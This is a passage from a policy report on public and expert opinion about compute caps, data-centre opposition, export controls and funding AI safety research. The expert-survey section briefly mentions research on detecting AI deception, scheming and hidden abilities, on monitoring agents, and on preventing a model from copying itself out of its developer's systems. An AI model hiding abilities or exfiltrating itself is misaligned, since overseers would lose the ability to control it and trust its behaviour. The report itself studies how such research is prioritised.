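*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an early version of such a cap. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, for example by requiring outside audits and risk estimates. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 used about 20 times the upper limit. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which people were already using. *Taking control* (Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) recommended the same limit and also called for companies training large models below it to show positive evidence of safety.

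Miotti's draft deferred most verification. States would first report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, then negotiate over inspections and an international agency.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, supplies many of the missing details. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that enforced four limits.

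| What the agreement limits | Level | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with oversight | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Governments forbid it |
| Training a new model at all | 10²⁴ FLOP | Governments forbid it |
| Chips outside monitored facilities | The computing power of 16 H100s | The owner must move the chips to a declared facility |

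The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Unlike Miotti's treaty, this agreement would let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could download many of these models, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. Governments could, however, prevent large-scale retraining. The coalition's technical body could also allow bigger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

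### Counting operations and finding chips

Computers can do arithmetic with numbers of different lengths, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer who trained a model with 16-bit numbers could claim to have used none. The 2025 agreement closes this loophole by counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If equivalence is proportional to length, a run of *N* operations on *b*-bit numbers counts as

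*N* × max(1, *b*/16).

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore earns no discount, while each 32-bit operation counts twice.

Governments would have to report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it began, including runs by private companies. They would also give the technical body an estimate of total compute and supervised access to the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site and would check that the developer used only techniques from an approved list. Either country's inspectors could refuse permission.

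The agreement limits chips as well as training because inspectors can check only the training runs they know about. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility, and would then update the register every 90 days. To find hidden chips, they would use supply-chain records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

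The choice of 16 chips follows from how fast they work. Sixteen H100s can do at most 16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, 73 days for 10²³ and two years for 10²⁴. Real training runs often achieve only about half the maximum speed, which would double these times. The chip rule is therefore much better at preventing illegal new models than illegal retraining, because someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would need about four years to exceed the limit for a new model but only five months to exceed the limit for retraining an old one.

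### Why a fixed cap becomes looser

Compute becomes a worse proxy for danger over time, as developers find algorithms that achieve the same results with fewer operations. The designers of the 2025 agreement cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after *t* years a run at a fixed limit *T* would achieve what would have taken *T* × 3^*t* at the start, so governments would have to lower the limit to *T*/3^*t* to keep capability constant.

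At that rate, in about 4.2 years a run of 10²² FLOP, which is small enough to need no approval, would match the largest run allowed at the start. To keep pace, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and it would eventually cover home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A cap might slow this progress, because researchers test new algorithms by training models, but it's hard to say by how much.

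Miotti's draft addresses this with conferences, held at least once a year, to review the limits and lower them over time. Under the 2025 agreement, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but either the United States or China could veto the change after 30 days. The agreement would also ban research into more efficient training, because AI could otherwise keep improving through better algorithms. Finke (2026) also argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, because algorithms and training data would continue to improve.

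Governments would also need a way to decide when to raise the limit. Finke recommends keeping it for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for relaxing it. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could still stay ahead of an outsider that began building one.

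The effect of a compute cap therefore depends on what governments do after setting it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP slows AI for a few years and then restricts it less and less if governments never lower it. The same cap comes close to an indefinite halt if they keep lowering it and ban the research that gets around it. A survey question that gave only the number would leave respondents to guess which policy they were supporting.

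### The few survey questions about size

Of the surveys in this report, the 2023 AIMS supplement came closest to asking about a compute cap. Anthis and colleagues found that 64% of respondents supported a ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. The question did not specify a size, and nobody knows how large such a data centre would have to be. In the same survey, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI itself, so respondents were probably reacting more to the AI than to the data centres. Bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids each had between 70% and 72% support, so support for the data-centre ban may partly reflect a general liking for bans on unfamiliar technology.

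Pollsters do not seem to have asked recently about a limit on training compute. None of the 35 questions in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is about one. Pollsters have asked about new data centres and about selling chips to other countries, and supporters of a compute limit might be tempted to use those answers as a substitute for answers about the limit itself.

### Data centres with and without rules for AI

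The AI Policy Institute asked about data centres the same way it asked about regulating AI, by presenting three options in pairs. The options were to let companies build data centres in the respondent's community with no AI-specific regulation, to let them build there with guardrails on the AI systems, or to allow no new data centres there.

| Pairing | All voters | Not sure | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
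|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ban or unregulated AI | 57–21 | 22 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |
| Local ban or AI guardrails | 38–47 | 15 | 44–44 | 29–54 | 41–42 |
| AI guardrails or unregulated AI | 73–6 | 20 | 72–8 | 76–6 | 71–5 |

Guardrails were more popular than both alternatives, as they were in the questions about AI itself. But they led a local ban by only 9 points, compared with 45 points over a ban on more powerful AI. The 9-point lead is barely larger than its margin of error, which is about 8 points with 544 effective respondents. The lead comes from Republicans, since Democrats were evenly split and independents nearly so.

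The guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, but nothing about a data centre's local effects, such as electricity prices, water use or noise. Even so, at least 19% of voters chose the local ban over unregulated AI but did not choose it over guardrails. Some of these voters probably opposed a data centre because of concerns about AI rather than the building. Others may have chosen guardrails because they sounded like a reasonable compromise or promised help for workers.

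The same poll shows that many people who oppose data centres don't want to stop AI development. Offered guardrails as the alternative, 38% of voters chose a local ban on data centres, while 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI over similar guardrails. At least 17% must therefore have chosen the local ban but not the ban on more powerful AI.

### Why people oppose data centres

In the October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities, according to The Pulse of NH. A similar share, 64%, supported the AIMS ban, but that is a very different policy.

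Most opponents of AI data centres give reasons that have little to do with the abilities of future AI systems. In a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, 61% opposed building more data centres for AI, mainly because of concerns about the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). A Quinnipiac poll from March found that 65% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026).

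TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports reasons for opposing AI data centres from a September poll of 1,503 likely voters by The New York Times and Siena University. In the poll, 32% cited water or the environment, 21% cited effects on local communities and resources, 18% generally distrusted or disliked AI, and 10% were concerned about its regulation. A minority therefore named AI itself, though some of the others may have shared that concern but named something else first.

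Even a small increase in energy bills also reduces support for local data centres. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would raise their energy bill by $5 a month and to 12% if the increase was $50. These drops reflect concern about energy bills rather than about whether the next AI model will be dangerous.

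Changes over time are better evidence that views of data centres and views of AI are separate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys. Over the same period, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If worry about AI had caused the rise in opposition, demand for regulation would probably have risen too, although at 68% it had less room to grow.

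In the same survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the United States negatively, compared with 29% of frequent users. Yet opposition to local data centres was almost the same in both groups. Using AI may make people more optimistic about it, or optimists may use it more, but in either case their optimism does not seem to extend to living near a data centre.

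Concern about how data centres affect nearby residents and home energy costs also grew during 2026. Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults, conducted in July and August. Since January, the share who thought data centres mostly harmed the quality of life of people nearby had risen from 30% to 49%, and the share who thought they mostly raised home energy costs had risen from 38% to 50%.

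### What moving a data centre would change

Suppose a company plans to train a frontier model in a new data centre outside Atlanta, and local opposition makes it build in a remote part of another state instead. People near Atlanta no longer have to worry about noise, water or the view. But the company still trains the same model with the same amount of compute, so someone who wants a compute cap because frontier AI could be dangerous gains at most a delay.

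A cap could also disappoint people who live near data centres. The 2025 agreement would allow a large data centre to run existing models for customers if it accepted monitoring. The data centre would still need land and cooling, and people nearby could still face higher electricity bills. A law like the one proposed by Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, described in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), might address those bills better. It would make data-centre operators pay for the extra electricity and water, but would not limit AI training.

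The two policies also apply at very different scales. Training a new model with 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 260 H100s running at half speed for 90 days. Those chips would cost roughly $8 million at the 2025 price. They could fit in a facility that few neighbours would notice, while the data centres that attract protests are often far larger. Even if all new construction stopped, existing buildings would hold enough chips to exceed the cap many times over.

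Local opposition could still slow frontier AI. TechRadar reported that New York's governor had ordered a one-year pause on new facilities and that more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centres. If enough places refuse, companies will have to wait longer or pay more for computing power. A national moratorium, like the one in Sanders's Senate bill, would be harder to avoid by moving to another state. People who worry about their electricity bills and people who worry about superintelligence might vote for the same moratorium. But politicians could not assume that people worried about their bills would also support a cap on training, especially if someone else offered to lower those bills.

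### Limiting everyone or limiting a rival

Polling on chips is mostly about keeping them from other countries. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 64% supported export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. The institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports similar support for particular bills. In that poll, 66% supported and 13% opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of exports of advanced AI chips and technology to countries of concern. The MATCH Act, which would require allied countries to match American export controls, was supported by 63% and opposed by 14%.

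These policies limit a rival's computing power but not American companies'. A universal cap would bind American companies too, and the 2025 agreement's designers accept that the United States would lose its technological lead as a result. Voters who support export controls to protect that lead would therefore have a strong reason to oppose a universal cap.

That motive may be common. The institute also asked in the June poll which goal of AI policy mattered more, and 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. The more popular answer combines two goals that could conflict. A universal cap, which would also bind China, might keep China from building more powerful AI, but it would reduce the American advantage. The poll doesn't show which goal voters would give up.

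A person can also support export controls while wanting a universal cap. The 2025 agreement would use export controls to prevent countries that refused to join from building what its members had agreed not to build. Someone who wants every country to stop could therefore give the same answer to the AI Policy Institute's question as someone who wants only China to stop.

The parties' answers are weak evidence that different people favour the two approaches. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72% to 61%) but less likely to support working with other countries on shared safety standards (49% to 55%). The gap on shared standards is small enough to be due to chance, and shared standards are much milder than a cap. Still, if the pattern is real, the voters who most want to restrict China's access to chips may be among the hardest to persuade to accept limits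 on chips in America.

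## Funding safety research compared with restricting development

A government can fund research on how to test, understand and control AI systems instead of restricting developers. It can give grants to universities, run its own institute, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute, or pay for outside researchers to use powerful models.

Private donors and AI companies already finance some of this work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, mention that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, called for proposals in 21 areas of research and wanted to spend $40 million on them. They also give a reason not to leave the work to companies. A developer may want to understate its model's abilities to meet regulatory standards, so it has little incentive to get better at finding hidden ones.

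Funding safety research reduces risk only if the research succeeds and developers use the results. For example, a public grant might pay a team to build a tool that notices when an AI agent copies files it shouldn't. The tool may stop a theft if it works and developers install it, but if they find it too slow and leave it out, the grant will have produced only a research paper.

### What $10 million might buy

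Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked experts which technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in the field, and 53 took part. The survey listed 105 research areas, but respondents rated only those they knew, about five each on average.

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The "importance" statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The "tractability" statement was that about $10 million in additional funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was its two average ratings multiplied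 together, with a maximum of 25.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
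| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The order of the top areas could easily change, because only three people rated the importance of the leading one. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. More people rated monitoring agents and detecting hidden abilities. The broader pattern is also more reliable than the exact order, with nine of the 15 leading areas involving evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms rather than removing their causes.

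The promise score also combines two statements about different degrees of success. The importance statement assumes that researchers solve the problem and that someone implements the solution, while the tractability statement requires only measurable progress. An area can therefore score well on both even if $10 million would be far from enough to solve the problem.

Experts thought that amount of funding was too little for some important work. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers scored 4.00 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this kind of security work.

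All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. This is encouraging, but most respondents work in these areas and might receive the funding.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues ranks areas to fund and deliberately leaves out governance and policy. A high score therefore doesn't mean that funding an area would reduce risk more than a testing requirement or a compute cap would. An expert who wanted to ban superintelligence could have given the same ratings as one who opposed all regulation.

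### Could research make limits unnecessary?

An opponent of restrictions can argue that funding safety research would make them unnecessary. If researchers learn to control AI faster than developers make it more powerful, developers will eventually know how to control each new system before they build it. Restrictions would then delay useful systems without preventing any harm.

A simple model shows what this argument needs. Suppose researchers have a backlog of *B* units of safety work to finish before anyone can reliably control the systems that already exist. Each year of AI progress adds *k* units, and researchers complete *r* units. After *t* years, the backlog is

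*B* + (*k* − *r*) × *t*.

The backlog disappears only if *r* is greater than *k*, and clearing it then takes *B*/(*r* − *k*) years. The table uses invented numbers, with a starting backlog of 6.

| Policy | Work added per year | Work completed per year | Years to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 2 | Never |
| Double the research | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Halve the pace of AI development | 1.5 | 2 | 12 |
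| Do both | 1.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Halt AI development, with no extra research | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The argument for funding research instead of restricting development is coherent, because doubling the research clears the backlog without any limits on development. But this takes six years, while developers keep releasing systems that nobody can reliably control. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those systems could do.

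The argument also requires safety research to outpace development, and recent evidence makes that look harder. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

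If AI help doubled the work added each year from 3 units to 6, the doubled research in the example, at 4 units a year, would fall behind. If AI also doubled what safety researchers could complete, to 8 units a year, they would clear the backlog in three years. AI may help capability research more than safety research, because developers can automatically score a model's abilities on well-specified tests, while researchers checking whether a model is hiding an ability have no known answers to compare their results with. One concern O'Brien and colleagues heard was that researchers may find the abilities they already suspect but miss the ones they don't expect.

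Safety research can also make AI more capable. One survey respondent had this worry about forecasting emergent abilities, the top-ranked area, because a developer who can predict what a larger AI system will do can also plan a better one. In the model, such research raises *k* as well as *r*.

Even successful research reduces risk only if developers act on it, and funding doesn't oblige them to. This matters especially for evaluations, which dominate the experts' list. Finding that a model can help make a biological weapon protects nobody unless someone then changes the model or withholds it. A company might do so voluntarily, but close competition gives it a reason not to. Mandatory standards would oblige companies to act, but they also depend on research to develop the tests they require.

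Some harms would remain even if developers applied everything that safety researchers learned. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Even assuming cost-effective mitigations, the experts put the probability above 10% for five of them, including the centralisation of power and the combined risk from inequality and unemployment. Both could be made worse by a model that does exactly what its owner wants.

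### Research needs time as well as money

Supporters of restriction can agree that safety research is essential and still argue that developers won't leave enough time for it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) estimates about a 50% chance that developing smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and warns that the answers will come too late.

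More funding can't fully make up for the time that safety research lacks. O'Brien and colleagues name a shortage of skilled researchers as one of the field's bottlenecks, and training a new researcher takes years. If a government doubled its grants next month, some of the money would probably go to higher salaries for people who already do this work. A restriction could give universities time to train more researchers.

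But a restriction produces no research by itself. If researchers completed nothing during a three-year halt, the backlog in the example would stay at 6 units. Researchers may also need the systems that a restriction would forbid, since some problems might appear only in more powerful models. This objection is weaker if the rule leaves current models in use, as the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would, because researchers still understand those models poorly. It becomes stronger the longer a halt lasts, since researchers may eventually learn most of what they can from the old models.

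A government would also have to decide when the research had succeeded. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper about AI systems that improve themselves, describes a sceptical group that listed several conditions, including a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity and the world. An inspector would probably struggle to certify that. A pause that ended only when researchers met such a condition could last for decades, but an easier condition might end it too early.

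The two policies therefore work better together than political debate, which treats them as rivals, would suggest. In the example, halving the pace of development clears the backlog in 12 years and doubling the research clears it in 6, but doing both clears it in 2.4. The real numbers are unknown, but the advantage of combining the policies is general, because each one widens the gap between the work completed and the work added.

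### What AI researchers say about safety research

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about safety research since 2016. It conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, announcing them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In that survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

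Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose between 2016 and 2022 and has changed little since. In 2016, 47% of respondents supported it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 70% for the 2023 round, about the same as in 2022. The 2023 and 2024 rounds differed by two points, which could easily be due to chance. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68%, but it defined AI safety more loosely, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions.

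The 2023 questionnaire asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". One version of the question defined safety research as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and gave examples such as making algorithms easier to interpret. AI Impacts also tried a different version, and the answers were almost the same.

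The question doesn't mention governments or money. A respondent who wanted companies to move staff from product development to safety would give the same answer as one who wanted a large public grant programme. The question also states no cost, so the 72% figure probably overestimates support for any particular budget. Respondents compare their ideal with current priorities, so the result could stay steady even if the amount of safety research they want has grown. O'Brien and colleagues say that funding has increased in recent years, and a large majority still wanted more.

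The sample has weaknesses too. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at those venues. The answers also predate the AI break-ins of 2026.

When the same survey asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If the two results cover the same researchers, at least 38% wanted more safety research but did not choose a slower pace, which is more than half of those who wanted more safety research. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured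 slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Would voters treat research funding like a climate subsidy?

Members of the public usually prefer subsidies for clean energy and spending on research to carbon taxes or bans on polluting products. One common explanation is that people notice the costs of subsidies and research less. A driver pays a carbon tax every time they buy petrol, while the cost of a solar subsidy is hard to see in the national budget. Support also depends on other factors, including whether people think a policy is fair.

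By analogy with climate policy, funding for AI safety research should be more popular than a pause or a cap. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because a carbon tax raises voters' own bills, whereas a testing rule for frontier AI raises a company's costs first. If visible costs put people off, strict rules for AI companies should also be popular. They are, even when pollsters mention, as Quinnipiac did, that the rules might slow development. Research funding comes from taxes, so some voters might think it costs them more than a testing rule does.

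Visible costs seem to matter in AI policy. In the Politico poll, even a small rise in energy bills cut support for a local data centre, and Gallego and Kuo found that arguments about cost could weaken support for AI regulation. But neither result compares research funding with a restriction.

Researchers could directly test whether research funding appeals to people partly because they don't see its cost. They would ask one random group to choose between funding and a pause without mentioning cost, and another to choose after reading what each would cost a typical household. A smaller lead for funding in the second group would mean that hidden costs explain part of its appeal. The question should also let people choose both, since a government could do both.

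The source of research funding might matter as much as the amount. A levy on AI companies would make the funding seem no more expensive to voters than a testing rule. It would also mildly restrict development, because the companies would have less to spend on training their next models.

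## What AI researchers and governance specialists prefer

Surveys of AI experts cover two groups. Technical researchers build AI systems or study how they work, and survey organisers usually find them through their papers at machine-learning conferences. Governance specialists study how companies and governments should control the technology, and organisers usually choose them by name. Most technical researchers want more safety research, but that doesn't necessarily mean they support restrictions on development.

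### Fifty practices for AI companies

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed specialists, a few weeks after the open letter of March 2023, on what the leading AI companies should do to reduce risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) The survey went to 92 people from AI companies, universities, non-profits and other organisations, and 51 (55%) replied. Respondents rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

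They agreed with nearly everything. The average practice had 85% support and less than 5% opposition.

| What companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before releasing it | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from rival companies scrutinise models before release | 0.7 |
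| Avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify rival companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |

A majority agreed with the statement that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and no more than about 13% disagreed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reprints all 50 statements, probably in order of average agreement, since the order matches the five highest and five lowest averages. Pausing comes 16th. Increasing training compute only gradually comes 41st, registering large training runs with a government 43rd, and avoiding jumps in capability 49th. The specialists apparently favored pausing when a company detects dangerous capabilities over limiting the speed of development in general.

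This support for pausing is weaker than it sounds. Respondents can each set their own threshold for "sufficiently dangerous", so someone who thinks no model will reach it for decades can agree without supporting a pause any time soon. The statement also leaves the decision to each company, whereas the open letter called for all of them to stop whether or not they had found anything dangerous. The 50 statements were about what companies should do, so agreeing with one doesn't imply wanting a law that requires it.

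### Which measures would work

Uuk and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether particular measures would reduce risk if governments required them. They invited 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey in August 2024. The panel's expertise covered AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Each expert judged 27 measures against four kinds of "systemic" risk, the European Union AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. These were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For each measure and risk, experts rated the claim that the measure would effectively reduce the risk, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The measures would apply to developers of models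 trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Experts were to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw them. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

Uuk and colleagues single out eight measures that did well on both tasks. For each measure, the table shows the lowest and highest share of respondents, across the four risks, who agreed it would work.

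| Measure | Share who thought it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks on how companies test for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Company structures for managing risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
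| Thresholds of intolerable risk | 51–78% |
| Filtering what users put in and what models put out | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits among their ten choices. Many valued an outsider's view of a model, but some warned that auditors lack standard methods and may miss risks that develop slowly.

Of the eight measures, the thresholds are the closest to a pause. A regulator or standards body, rather than the company as in the 2023 statement, would set a limit on risk or capability, and companies would have to be ready to stop development and deployment immediately if a model crossed it. Many experts doubted that companies would really stop, because their competitors might not. The instructions tried to exclude such doubts by having experts assume that companies would carry out the measure well, but some ratings probably include them anyway.

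Capability restrictions, another of the 27 measures, would limit what a released model can do, for example by preventing it from setting its own goals, carrying out long tasks or browsing the web. They would not limit training. Several experts expected them to help against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and against attacks on critical infrastructure. But several doubted they were feasible, because companies profit from these abilities and it is hard to remove one without affecting others. Several feared that restrictions would drive development underground or that skilled programmers would get around them.

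At least 91% of the experts treated every measure as feasible, which is compatible with these doubts. The survey's "not feasible" answer was only for measures that science was not yet ready to support, so an expert who thought capability restrictions were technically possible but commercially hopeless had no reason to choose it.

Pre-registration was the closest of the 27 measures to a rule about training compute. Developers would tell a government about large training runs in advance. Several experts thought this would help officials prepare, but some noted that it would reduce risk only if officials could also intervene. One worried that it might become a "licence to compute" that governments could abuse.

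The list of measures that the panel rated did not include a compute cap or a ban on superintelligence. Uuk and colleagues looked partly for practices that some companies had already adopted, so such measures were unlikely to appear. When asked for other ideas, experts proposed some much stricter ones, including licences for models, inspections of data centres to prevent unauthorised frontier training, and coordinated periods in which all developers would stop work. Each idea may have come from only one person, but they suggest that the list left out some measures the panel would have supported.

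A high rating also doesn't mean an expert wants a measure, as Uuk and colleagues point out. The ratings did not cover each measure's downsides. An expert could think thresholds would work very well and still oppose them because they would delay useful systems.

### Desirable but unlikely

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI policy, run between April and June 2024. The Delphi method usually moves experts towards agreement, but this variant aims to bring out their disagreements. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of non-profits and think tanks. They rated how desirable and how likely several possible developments were, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

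| Possible development | Desirability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions on AI | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years, because of safety concerns | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Strong global governance, through treaties or international bodies, had the widest gap between desirability and perceived likelihood. Of the 21 experts who rated its desirability, 18 called it desirable or very desirable, but only six of the 22 who rated its likelihood thought it likely or very likely.

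Severe restrictions on models divided the panel much more. Ten experts thought them desirable, five thought them undesirable, and six were neutral. No more than three of 22 thought them likely. Some experts may have disliked the statement because it specifically included open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. One expert argued that concentration of power was the major risk and that policy should shape the development of open AI.

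A policy can be feasible even if experts consider it unlikely. A treaty can be unlikely because inspectors could not enforce it, or because governments that could enforce it don't want to. In the second case, a government that rejected the treaty as unrealistic would be reasoning in a circle, since the experts' forecast already includes their guess about what that government will do. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that talk of an AI race contributes to the gap, because it makes the more desirable options look like ways to lose.

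In the second round, 11 of 19 experts agreed and four disagreed that the EU should regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips needed to develop AI, rather than only how people use it. This shows some support for regulating compute, but not necessarily for capping it. When asked about risks to democratic societies in the first round, 12 of 22 experts named the concentration of power in AI companies, more than any other risk. Someone worried about this might want antitrust rules for cloud computing, or public data centres that smaller developers could use, and either could increase the total amount of training.

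The panel was much clearer about voluntary measures, with 80% disagreeing that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. But only three of the 29 participants worked in industry, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the panel more favourable to regulation.

### Researchers and the public on the same questions

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Both groups answered the same questions, which makes their views easier to compare. The survey was about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel things from its own point of view, as a person feels pain. Most people in both groups doubted that such AI existed yet. Frontier AI need not have subjective experience, so someone might want to discourage AI that can suffer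 while welcoming more powerful AI that can't.

The table shows the percentages who agreed and disagreed with statements about what governments should do. The averages are on a scale from −2 to 2 and leave out people who answered "I don't know".

| Governments should... | Researchers: agree–disagree | Public: agree–disagree | Researchers' average | Public's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass regulation now | 41–40 | 66–17 | −0.09 | +0.81 |
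| Discourage development and deployment | 24–55 | 41–27 | −0.53 | +0.30 |
| Ban such systems | 15–66 | 31–41 | −0.91 | −0.13 |
| Pass regulation once such systems exist or soon will | 38–43 | 40–38 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Never regulate them | 11–78 | 13–70 | −1.17 | −0.99 |

Both groups preferred immediate regulation to discouragement, and discouragement to a ban, but the public was more favourable to all three, by 0.8 to 0.9 points. The two groups hardly differed on waiting to regulate until such systems exist or are close, and large majorities of both rejected the option of never regulating them. They therefore disagreed mostly about restricting this kind of AI before it exists.

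A greater readiness among the public to agree with any statement doesn't explain the gap, because only 27% of the public agreed that developers should actively try to build such systems, compared with 41% of researchers.

### Knowledge, interest and selection

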